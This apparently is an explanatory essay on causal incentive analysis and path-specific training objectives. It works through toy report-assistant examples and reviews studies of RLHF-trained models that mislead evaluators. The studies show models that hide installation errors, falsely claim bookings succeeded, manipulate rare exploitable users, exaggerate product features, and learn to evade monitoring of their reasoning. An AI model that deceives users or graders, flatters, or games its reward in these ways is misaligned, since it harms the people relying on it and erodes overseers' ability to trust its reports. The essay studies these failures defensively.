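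Averages can also hide harm. If a recommender pushes half its users to the political left and the other half equally far to the right, the average view doesn't change. Detecting rare harm requires a large test group. If a system harms 1% of its users, a test on 300 people has about a 5% chance of including no one who is harmed (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Farquhar and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume stability for parts of a system that developers can isolate, such as the code that calculates the reward. They think the same of political preferences, which already withstand competing pressures. But people who resist pressure from newspapers and relatives may not resist a system that talks to each of them every day.

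### The objection from shared information

Armstrong and Gorman argue that an agent may keep behaving manipulatively after developers have removed its incentive to do so. They were criticizing the remedy of predicting clicks from a user's original opinions. In their example, a system in a mobile game chooses an opponent for each new player and earns a reward when the player buys something. A player who loses to an opponent with an expensive mace may blame the mace for the loss and buy one, although a cheaper longsword is just as good.

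To remove the incentive to mislead the player, the developers reward the system for what she would have bought if she still ranked the weapons as she did originally. But during the match, she also learned how to use the weapon she saw.

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | Her ranking of the weapons | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| longsword | longsword | original | longsword |
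| mace | mace | changed | mace |
| mace | mace | original | no records |

The new reward depends on the last row, which never occurs. The records fit two explanations of how players choose a weapon. If players buy the weapon they rank highest, the player in the last row would buy the longsword, and the system would gain nothing from choosing an opponent with a mace. If they buy the weapon they have learned to use, she would buy the mace. A system that has learned the second explanation will keep choosing opponents with maces despite the new reward.

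A few unusual players might supply the missing records. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then treat every player according to what it had learned from the artist.

The report example has the same weakness if the developers train a model to predict the evaluator's rating from the report and the filled-in belief. Evaluators always believe the report, so the two inputs are identical in every record. A model that predicts 1 when the belief is "works" fits these records, and so does one that predicts 1 when the report reads "works". With broken software, an honest baseline and the usual log check, a false report scores 0 under the first model and a true one scores 0.2. Under the second model, they score 1 and 0.2, the same as under the original reward.

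Developers can guard against this by collecting records in which the two inputs differ. For example, they could give some evaluators a trusted test result that contradicts the report, then check that the model's predictions follow the belief. This is harder in the game, where the same match changes both the player's skill and her opinion.

### The reply and a change of name

*Agent Incentives* accepts that an agent may influence a variable without having a control incentive over it, especially when the variable and the reward are statistically dependent. It defends the control incentive concept as a description of the agent's instrumental goals.

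Carey and colleagues called this a "control incentive" in 2020. The 2021 paper renamed it an "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish control as a means from control as a side effect. The later concept of an impact incentive covers both. Armstrong replied that the danger is greater than the term "side effect" suggests, because the agent can learn to act as though it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

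The reply is correct about what the definition covers, and a good model would deal with the missing records in the mace example. But Armstrong's answer points to a problem that remains even when every estimate is exact.

### Paying for a positive tone

In a version of the report example with one change, the developers give the 0.2 bonus for a positive tone instead of a true report. Only "works" earns the bonus, because it is good news. The table shows the path-specific scores with an honest baseline, leaving out the constant.

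| Software | Belief used in the score | Score for reporting "works" | Score for reporting "broken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | "works" | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 1 + 0 = 1.0 |
| broken | "broken" | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The assistant does best by always reporting "works". It has no incentive to influence the evaluator's belief, because the score uses the same value for that belief whatever the assistant writes. But the report still misleads her in the 30% of cases where the software is broken.

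Under the ordinary reward, always reporting "works" would earn 1.2 on average, and honest reporting would earn 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84. Of the 0.36 difference, 0.30 comes through the evaluator's belief and 0.06 from the tone. The path-specific objective removes the 0.30, which is five sixths of the gain from misreporting. The remaining 0.06 is still enough to make the assistant always report "works", so its reports are identical to those of an assistant trained on the ordinary reward.

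The path-specific assistant does not deceive the evaluator under Sahbane and colleagues' definition, because it isn't trying to change her decision, but she may still release broken software.

The problem is that a remaining part of the reward favours the same reports as the removed incentive did. A tester can look for this by calculating how much each remaining part gives for a false report and for a true one. Here the developers could bring back the log check and reward a true report with more than 0.2. They could also let the assistant earn the tone bonus for constructively worded bad news. The bonus would then favour neither verdict, but the assistant would still need some other reward for telling the truth.

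Another approach is to penalize side effects directly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an action that greatly changes how well the agent could pursue a set of unrelated goals, on the assumption that such an action probably also affects what people care about. The paper's method adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent runs, which gives a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. Such penalties do not require anyone to notice the tone bonus in advance. But a false report about one program may hardly change what the assistant could achieve elsewhere, so the penalty could easily miss it.

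### A wrong diagram and incomplete training

Even the narrower guarantee that the objective doesn't reward influencing the belief depends on a correct diagram, and it may not be possible to detect an error in the diagram from records of behaviour alone. Farquhar and colleagues list finding the right diagram as an unsolved problem, because it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables.

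An evaluator might run the log check herself and, when she already believes the software works, sign it off without opening the logs. The diagram then needs an arrow from her belief to the log check. If the modeller leaves it out, the developers will fill in her belief in one part of the reward but use the log result she actually recorded in the other. If the software is broken, a false report makes her sign it off, so the report agrees with the record and earns 0.2 entirely through her belief. A true report makes her open the logs and also earns 0.2, so honesty no longer has an advantage.

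A tester can find the missing arrow by changing the evaluator's belief while keeping the software and the report the same. If the log result changes, the arrow exists.

Incomplete training causes a different problem, because a half-trained agent may not yet have learned the behaviour that the remaining reward favours. In the original report example, honest reporting gets the highest average path-specific score, 0.90, and always reporting "works" gets 0.84. An assistant that misreports three quarters of broken programs gets 0.855. That is within 0.05 of the maximum, so developers might think that training had nearly finished.

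The risk is greatest when the starting assistant has already learned to say "works" in earlier training. The new objective gives it no incentive to keep this habit, but only the 0.2 from the log check trains it to stop. Testers should therefore count false reports about broken software separately instead of relying on the average score.

### What the system learned to pursue

Incentive analysis describes the objective that training maximizes, but the trained system may have learned a different goal that produced the same behaviour during training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to study this possibility.

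They ask whether developers can train a system to answer honestly without being able to check its answers. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the system considers most likely. In one of their examples, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When he repeats a wrong call from them, he is honest but not truthful.

If a system is capable enough and has enough information to work out the answer, its best guess will be correct, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. Developers who could reward every true answer would therefore be rewarding honesty.

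In practice, an evaluator, which can be a person or an automatic procedure, decides which answers count as true. Friedl and colleagues call a system an evaluation simulator if it gives the answer the evaluator would consider true, regardless of what the system itself believes. They prove two results about such systems.

The first covers an evaluator whose mistakes during training the system can learn to predict. Every system that maximizes its reward is then an evaluation simulator. Reward depends on matching the evaluator's verdict, so when the system can foresee a wrong verdict, it maximizes its reward by giving the same wrong answer. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the system cannot anticipate them.

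The second result is more surprising. Training may still produce an evaluation simulator even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. The proof depends on a more general lemma, which the report example can illustrate. Here the evaluator in Friedl and colleagues' sense is the log check, because it determines which reports earn the 0.2. The assistant inspects each program itself, so it knows whether the program works.

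| Program | Result of the log check | Report from an assistant that aims at the truth | Report from an assistant that aims to match the log check |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | "works" | "works" |
| has a fault that the logs record | broken | "broken" | "broken" |
| has a fault that the logs miss | works | "broken" | "works" |

If training includes only programs from the first two rows, both assistants send the same reports and earn the highest possible reward. Friedl and colleagues call such a training environment ambiguous between the two goals, meaning that both goals have the same optimal policies in every situation used for training. If the training procedure might produce any assistant that earns the highest reward, it might produce the second one. That assistant fails when it meets a program from the third row, even though it is still good at matching the log check. Researchers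 call this kind of competent failure goal misgeneralization.

### Which assumptions the proofs need

The first result holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility, if the best policy depends on how likely the different states of the world are and the answer does not change anything else that affects the reward. The ordinary report example breaks the last condition, because the report changes the evaluator's belief and the belief changes the reward. The second result does not need these conditions, because its proof only has to show that a suitable evaluation simulator exists.

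The result requires the training procedure to be indifferent between systems that earn the highest reward. Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers can tell, it could produce either. They leave this condition out of the abstract, where they state more broadly that no training strategy based only on behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent.

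The result shows that an evaluation simulator is possible, but not how probable one is. If the conditions hold, developers can't infer honesty from perfect scores. Real training methods probably favour some kinds of goal over others, though, and developers who understood those tendencies might be able to rule out the simulator. They might also give feedback on a system's internal workings as well as its answers, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future research.

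Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. Without these assumptions, the problem would be harder because it might be unclear what an honest answer is.

### Why cutting the path does not solve this

In the formal proofs, the system's answer does not influence the evaluator's verdict about the correct answer. No path leads from the answer through the verdict to the reward, so a path-specific objective has no such path to remove and differs from the ordinary objective only by a constant. An evaluation simulator reports what the evaluator would have concluded anyway and does not try to change what the evaluator believes.

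The lemma about ambiguous goals holds for any training objective, so it applies to path-specific training too. The path-specific objective does rule out some goals that ordinary training allows. For example, an assistant that only wanted the evaluator to believe in the software would misreport broken programs during training and score 0 where a true report scores 0.2. But an assistant could still learn to report truthfully while the log check is running and try to win the evaluator's confidence when it is not. If the log check runs throughout training, this assistant gets the highest path-specific score. Once the developers switch the check off, the assistant starts to influence the evaluator's belief on purpose, although the training objective never rewarded that.

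A tester can look for particular goals of this kind by creating situations where those goals would lead to different behaviour. For the assistant that matches the log check, the developers could plant faults that the logs miss. For the other assistant, they could switch the log check off and inspect the software themselves. If either assistant fails, the developers can add these cases to the training, which removes that ambiguity. The second result then applies again to the situations still missing from training, if the evaluator would make a mistake in at least one of them.

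## Applying the method to language models

Language models write text that people read and often believe, so their training frequently includes a path through somebody's belief. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators compare answers, developers fit a reward model that predicts which answers evaluators prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers can also train on ratings from users, or use an automated grader to score an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. Each of these set-ups has its own causal diagram.

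### Three diagrams

When the reward model is frozen during training, the diagram needs only the question, the answer and the score. The answer is the decision, and the question and the answer both have arrows to the score. The evaluators gave their ratings before this training began, so no answer can change what they believed.

With live user feedback, the causal diagram again includes a person, who reads the answer, forms a belief and gives a rating. In a longer conversation, the user's belief also affects what she writes next and what she does, and both can change her later ratings.

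An agent produces reasoning, actions and a final report. A grader, which may be a test program or another language model, reads some or all of this. If the grader is a language model, it can accept a false report just as an evaluator can, and the path from the report through the grader's verdict to the reward has the same form as *R* → *B* → *U* in the report example.

| Set-up | Path that can reward misleading text | Can the output change a person's belief and gain reward that way? |
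|---|---|---|
| frozen reward model | answer → predicted rating | no |
| live user feedback | answer → user's belief → rating, now or later | yes |
| agent with an automated grader | report → grader's verdict → reward | no, but it can mislead the grader |

### Why freezing the reward model is not enough

Suppose the developers of the report assistant collect ratings from evaluators who believe every report, train a reward model on those ratings and then freeze it. The evaluators gave 1 to every report that said "works" and 0 to every report that said "broken", so the reward model does the same. If the log check still adds 0.2 for a true report, the assistant gets 1 for a false report about broken software and 0.2 for a true one. These rewards are the same as in the original example, even though nobody reads the reports during training.

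A path-specific objective that blocks the arrow from the report to the evaluator's belief would have no effect here, because the diagram no longer contains her belief. Her past mistakes are now part of the rule that calculates the score. Kenton and colleagues' condition on mechanisms detects this problem, since the reward model's rule would change if evaluators had responded differently to reports.

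The developers therefore have to correct the ratings before they train the reward model. For example, they could collect ratings from evaluators who have tested the software themselves instead of relying on the report. If the reward model also receives the test results, it can learn to ignore the report. The 0.2 from the log check then makes honesty optimal.

### Evaluators who see only part of the situation

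Evaluators who reason carefully can still give misleading ratings because they may not see everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so an empty log could mean that it did not try to install a program, or that it tried, failed and hid the error.

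In an invented example, a successful installation is worth 6 to the evaluator, no attempt is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6. Half of all attempts succeed. When she sees an empty log, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure, so she values the outcome at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

| Agent's policy | True average value | Average value as it looks to the evaluator |
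|---|---|---|
| do not try | 0 | −0.6 |
| try, and show errors | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| try, and hide errors | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 0 | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7 |

Training on her feedback favours hiding errors, although showing them is better for her. This would change if she thought the probability that an empty log meant a hidden failure was above 5/6, because the empty log would then look worse to her than a visible error. In Lang and colleagues' version of this example, trained agents switched policy exactly where the theory predicted.

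Too much suspicion causes a different problem, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. In another of their examples, a successful installation normally prints no message. An evaluator who assumes that silence means the agent skipped the installation will reward it for printing a long log, even though she would rather not read one.

They prove that these are the only two ways in which such training can go wrong, if what the evaluator sees is a fixed function of what happened. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the value it appears to have. Then

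$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-},$$

where $\bar{E}^{+}$ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the outcome and $\bar{E}^{-}$ the average amount by which she underestimates it. Suppose training finds a policy that looks best but is not truly best, while the truly best policy does not look best. Compared with the truly best policy, the one from training has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so the left side is larger. It must therefore cause more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better and causes more overestimation. Overjustification is when a policy is truly worse and causes less underestimation.

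The same result applies to direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on evaluators' comparisons without a separate reward model. Deceptive inflation does not require intent by the agent, unlike deception as Sahbane and colleagues define it.

Friedl and colleagues note that developers cannot give feedback that depends directly on a variable they do not observe, so a causal diagram cannot have an arrow from that variable to the reward. If the evaluator sees only the log, the state of the installation can affect her feedback only through the log, which the agent can edit.

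### Evaluators approve more wrong answers after training

Lang and colleagues used simulated evaluators, whereas Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The people evaluated a model's work on two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

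The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For the questions, they used two reward models, one that imitated human judgements of such arguments and a general one trained on users' preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

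Afterwards, 35 people had up to three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had up to ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training. The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with the correct ones for 250 questions in each task. The last column of the table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

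| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers hardly became more correct, but their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. The models' programs became harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

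Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

The people who judged the outputs had no part in the training, so the models could not gain reward by misleading them. In incentive analysis, misleading them counts as a side effect, because the models learned to produce what the reward favoured and those outputs happened to mislead people. The absence of a live person from the diagram is therefore only weak evidence that a model will not mislead people.

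The problem is also hard to detect from a model's internal activity. One method that uses this activity had almost perfectly detected a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on the model from their own programming experiment, it did little better than chance.

### Training on live user feedback

A live user gives the model information about the particular person who will rate it, which a frozen reward model usually doesn't. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model does with this information. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users, which were played by other language models in conversations of one or two exchanges.

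In one environment, a user asks the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tend to give bad ratings when the model mentions the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another environment, simulated clients of a therapy chatbot give good ratings when it encourages harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to do so.

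In a third environment, the path from the model's answer to its reward is longer. The user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then decides. If she tries it, the simulation gives her a good experience, which improves her later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would try it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, but it shows how an answer can earn reward through a user's action as well as through her immediate opinion.

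They then made only some of the therapy clients exploitable. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful habits, while treating almost everyone else appropriately.

Even a small gain in reward can favor targeting particular users. Suppose 2% of users give a reward of 1 for encouragement and 0 for sound advice, and the other 98% do the reverse. A model that gives everyone sound advice earns 0.98 on average. A model that can tell the two groups apart can earn 1 by giving each group the response it rewards. The gain from targeting is only 0.02, but the reward includes no penalty to offset it.

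In the diagram, targeting requires an information link from the user's character to the answer. Without that link, the model would have to treat all users alike, and sound advice would be best. Williams and colleagues similarly point out that a model usually has no information about the individual paid evaluator who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that evaluators share. Removing the link is harder with users, because they reveal a lot about themselves in the conversation.

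### Why filtering the ratings can fail

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They added ordinary safety data to the training, but this had little effect on the therapy chatbot even when it made up 75% of the data. They also used another language model to remove conversations with harmful answers before training, which helped in some environments. In the booking environment, the model stopped falsely claiming success but learned to discourage users from booking, for example by questioning whether the weather was right for the trip.

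Like Sahbane and colleagues' shield, the filter leaves the path through the user's belief in place, so the model can still gain from answers that influence the user if the judge doesn't flag them. A path-specific objective would remove that gain, but only for the beliefs that the modeller included. If she filled in only what the user believes about the booking, the model could still gain by changing what the user thinks of the trip.

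Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change in the trained models. When only 2% of therapy clients were exploitable, the scores were the same as before training. To find this kind of behaviour, testers therefore need conversations like those in training, including conversations with the rare users the model has learned to treat differently.

No real users took part, so the experiment cannot show how often people give exploitable ratings. Williams and colleagues also trained over up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this result to unstable training, so it is not good evidence that longer conversations are safe.

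### Findings since 2025

Later work supports the 2024 findings and adds a possible remedy. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers, collected immediately after each conversation. During training, the customers' satisfaction rose while the actual value of their purchases fell. The assistants had learned to exaggerate, for instance by claiming that a television had a feature it lacked. Similar training for restaurant and course recommendations had the same effect.

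*AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), lists three sources of an incentive to deceive: flawed rewards, deceptive examples in the training data, and goals that generalize badly. The survey recommends better objectives alongside other measures, such as limits on a system's tools. A path-specific objective addresses only flawed rewards, so a model could still copy deceptive habits from human text.

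Misreporting also remains a problem in much more capable systems. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal article in which the company says the model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. This resembles the false booking claims, but the article does not establish the cause, so the case is not evidence about any particular reward.

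### Ratings after the outcome is known

As a remedy, Liang and colleagues propose hindsight feedback, in which the evaluator rates a conversation only after seeing its outcome. The customer first talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the feature she needed.

Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation and $V(s,z)$ the value she would get if the world were in state $s$ and she acted on $z$. The two kinds of rating estimate

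$$\text{immediate: } \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}[V(s,z)] \qquad\quad \text{hindsight: } \mathbb{E}_{s\sim w}[V(s,z)].$$

An immediate rating uses $b$, what the user believes after the conversation, as the state of the world, while a hindsight rating uses $w$, the simulator's own estimate. The developers leave the conversation out of the simulator's input, so the assistant cannot change $w$ by what it writes.

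Both formulas still contain $z$, because the user's beliefs affect what she does. Hindsight feedback therefore keeps the path from the answer, through her belief and decision, to the outcome. It weakens only the path on which a pleasant belief leads to a good rating by itself.

In the report example, suppose the evaluator releases the software if she believes it works. Releasing working software is worth 1 to her, releasing broken software is worth −1, and holding it back is worth 0. She rates the assistant either by the value she expects or, with hindsight, by the value she gets.

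| Software | Report | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | "works" | 1 | 1 |
| works | "broken" | 0 | 0 |
| broken | "works" | 1 | −1 |
| broken | "broken" | 0 | 0 |

Always reporting "works" earns 1 with immediate ratings but 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 with hindsight ratings, while honesty earns 0.7 with either. Hindsight ratings therefore make honesty optimal even without the log check. A path-specific objective would also remove the gain from giving the evaluator a false belief, but it would not reward the assistant for informing the evaluator.

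Hindsight feedback works here because the simulator has accurate information about whether the software is broken. The simulator's mistakes can make a misleading answer optimal even when they don't depend on the answer and so, as Liang and colleagues emphasize, give the assistant no reason to exploit them. If the simulator's only information is that 70% of programs work, releasing a program gets an average reward of 0.4 whether or not that program works, and holding it back gets 0. The assistant then does best by always reporting "works".

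### How well hindsight feedback worked

In the shopping experiments, a customer's true value was −1 if the product did not meet her requirement, 0 if she bought nothing, and the lowest suitable price divided by the price she paid if the product did meet it. Training a small model, Llama-2-7B, on immediate ratings produced an average value of −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings raised the average to 0.18 with a larger model as the simulator and to 0.12 with the assistant's own model as the simulator.

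Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants on 200 people. Participants chose a product with an assistant's help and rated the conversation from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating on the same scale.

| Training | First rating | Second rating | True value | Share who regretted their choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
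| immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so developers who looked only at those would have missed the difference. The study covered 10 shopping scenarios, with answers the researchers had generated beforehand. A language model provided the training feedback, so the experiment shows that people benefited from the result but does not show that human evaluators can provide good hindsight feedback.

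The method can reward deception if the harm appears after the simulation ends. Liang and colleagues give a bound for this error. If rewards lie within a range of size $\Delta$ and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, stopping after $N$ steps changes the comparison between two outcomes by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\Delta = 1$, the bound is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The bound holds only if the simulated steps are accurate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complicated processes with many stages, where harm is also likely to appear late.

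### Automated graders and hidden reasoning

Many language models write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Developers can monitor this text for signs of cheating. If a grader also reads the text and the grader's verdict affects the reward, the diagram has a path from the reasoning through the verdict to the reward. The model can then increase its reward by writing reasoning that looks good to the grader.

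OpenAI recommends leaving this arrow out. In September 2026, it published guidelines on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines advise developers not to let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to evade monitoring. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning if its findings do not affect the reward. Training on outputs alone may still shape the reasoning, because the reasoning affects the output, which in turn affects the reward.

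The training code can contain an arrow that the diagram leaves out. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a case in which graders saw the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI looked for signs that this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Its analysis was reassuring, and the review mostly agrees with it. Developers can check for an arrow from the reasoning to the score by changing only the reasoning in a recorded transcript and running the grader again, since a different score would show that the arrow exists.

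OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company also measures during training how easily monitors can detect unsafe behaviour. This matters because a grader that never sees the reasoning can still reward a false final report.

The September guidelines also recommend adjusting graders to penalize models that exploit their test environment. This penalty has the same weakness as the booking filter, because it lowers the reward only for cheating that the grader detects.

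### What a full path-specific objective would need

To score an answer $a$ to a question $q$ with a path-specific objective, developers would need a baseline answer $\bar a$, a model $\hat b$ of what the evaluator would believe after reading it, and a model $\hat r$ of how she would rate the actual answer while holding that belief. The score would be

$$\hat r\big(q,\; a,\; \hat b(q,\bar a)\big).$$

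The belief model is probably the hardest part. A long answer can change dozens of beliefs, and people do not form a complete picture of what happened. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what an evaluator expects about the features that matter for the reward, such as whether an installation succeeded.

Lang and colleagues tested a related use of a belief model in their installation examples. They used the model to infer a simulated evaluator's true preferences from feedback that reflected her mistaken beliefs, rather than to fill in a belief. Ordinary training failed in all four cases. Training with the correct belief model found the best policy in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck.

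The remaining failure shows that even a perfect belief model may not be enough to infer the right reward. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. How the evaluator values success in each case therefore cannot be inferred separately from her choices, however many logs she compares, and the inferred reward may favour hiding errors. Lang and colleagues prove that, without this ambiguity, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

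The baseline answer could come from an older model with fixed behaviour, so developers would not need to know the truth for every training question.

Conversations make the baseline much harder to work out. The user's next message depends on what she has just read, so the actual and baseline conversations soon diverge. Her message can also affect both the task and her later beliefs, which makes it a recanting witness, like the shared folder in the earlier example. Developers would therefore need a simulated user.

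As in the report example, the rating model also needs data from evaluators whose beliefs do not match the answer.

Adding up separate rewards, such as one for passing tests and one for the evaluator's opinion, again makes the task easier, but some rewards can't be written as a sum. Friedl and colleagues mention combining a score for truthful answers with a score for the task by taking the lower of the two. If the score that uses the filled-in belief is 0.3, the reward stays at 0.3 even when the task score rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so a poor baseline could stop the model from learning the task.

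### Costs and current evidence

For single answers, the method can require little extra computing. If developers normally generate and rate eight answers to each question, a path-specific version would need one more answer and one belief prediction, which all eight scores could share. Most of the effort would go into collecting data on beliefs and keeping the models accurate as the answers change. In conversations, developers would also have to simulate the rest of the exchange after each answer they score.

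None of the language-model experiments described here used a full path-specific objective. The tests by Farquhar and colleagues and by Sahbane and colleagues used only small simulations and games. The MONA experiments trained a language model with some causal paths removed, but they did not fill in anyone's beliefs. Someone may have tried the full method without this being public, since companies do not publish everything about how they train their models.

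Williams and colleagues doubt that Farquhar and colleagues' proposal, or others like it, can prevent harm without unrealistic assumptions. Their experiments do not test whether it can, because none of the remedies they tried removed the reward for influencing the user.

A practical first test would use a coding agent with a language model as its grader. The developers could plant known faults in programs and have the agent report on them to the grader. Before scoring, they would show the grader a default report and save its estimate of whether the program works. They would score each actual report using that saved estimate and add a reward for correctly identifying the planted faults. Unlike a person, the grader can be reset to the same state for every report, so the developers could calculate the score exactly. They could then compare the agent's false reports with those of an agent trained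 in the ordinary way.
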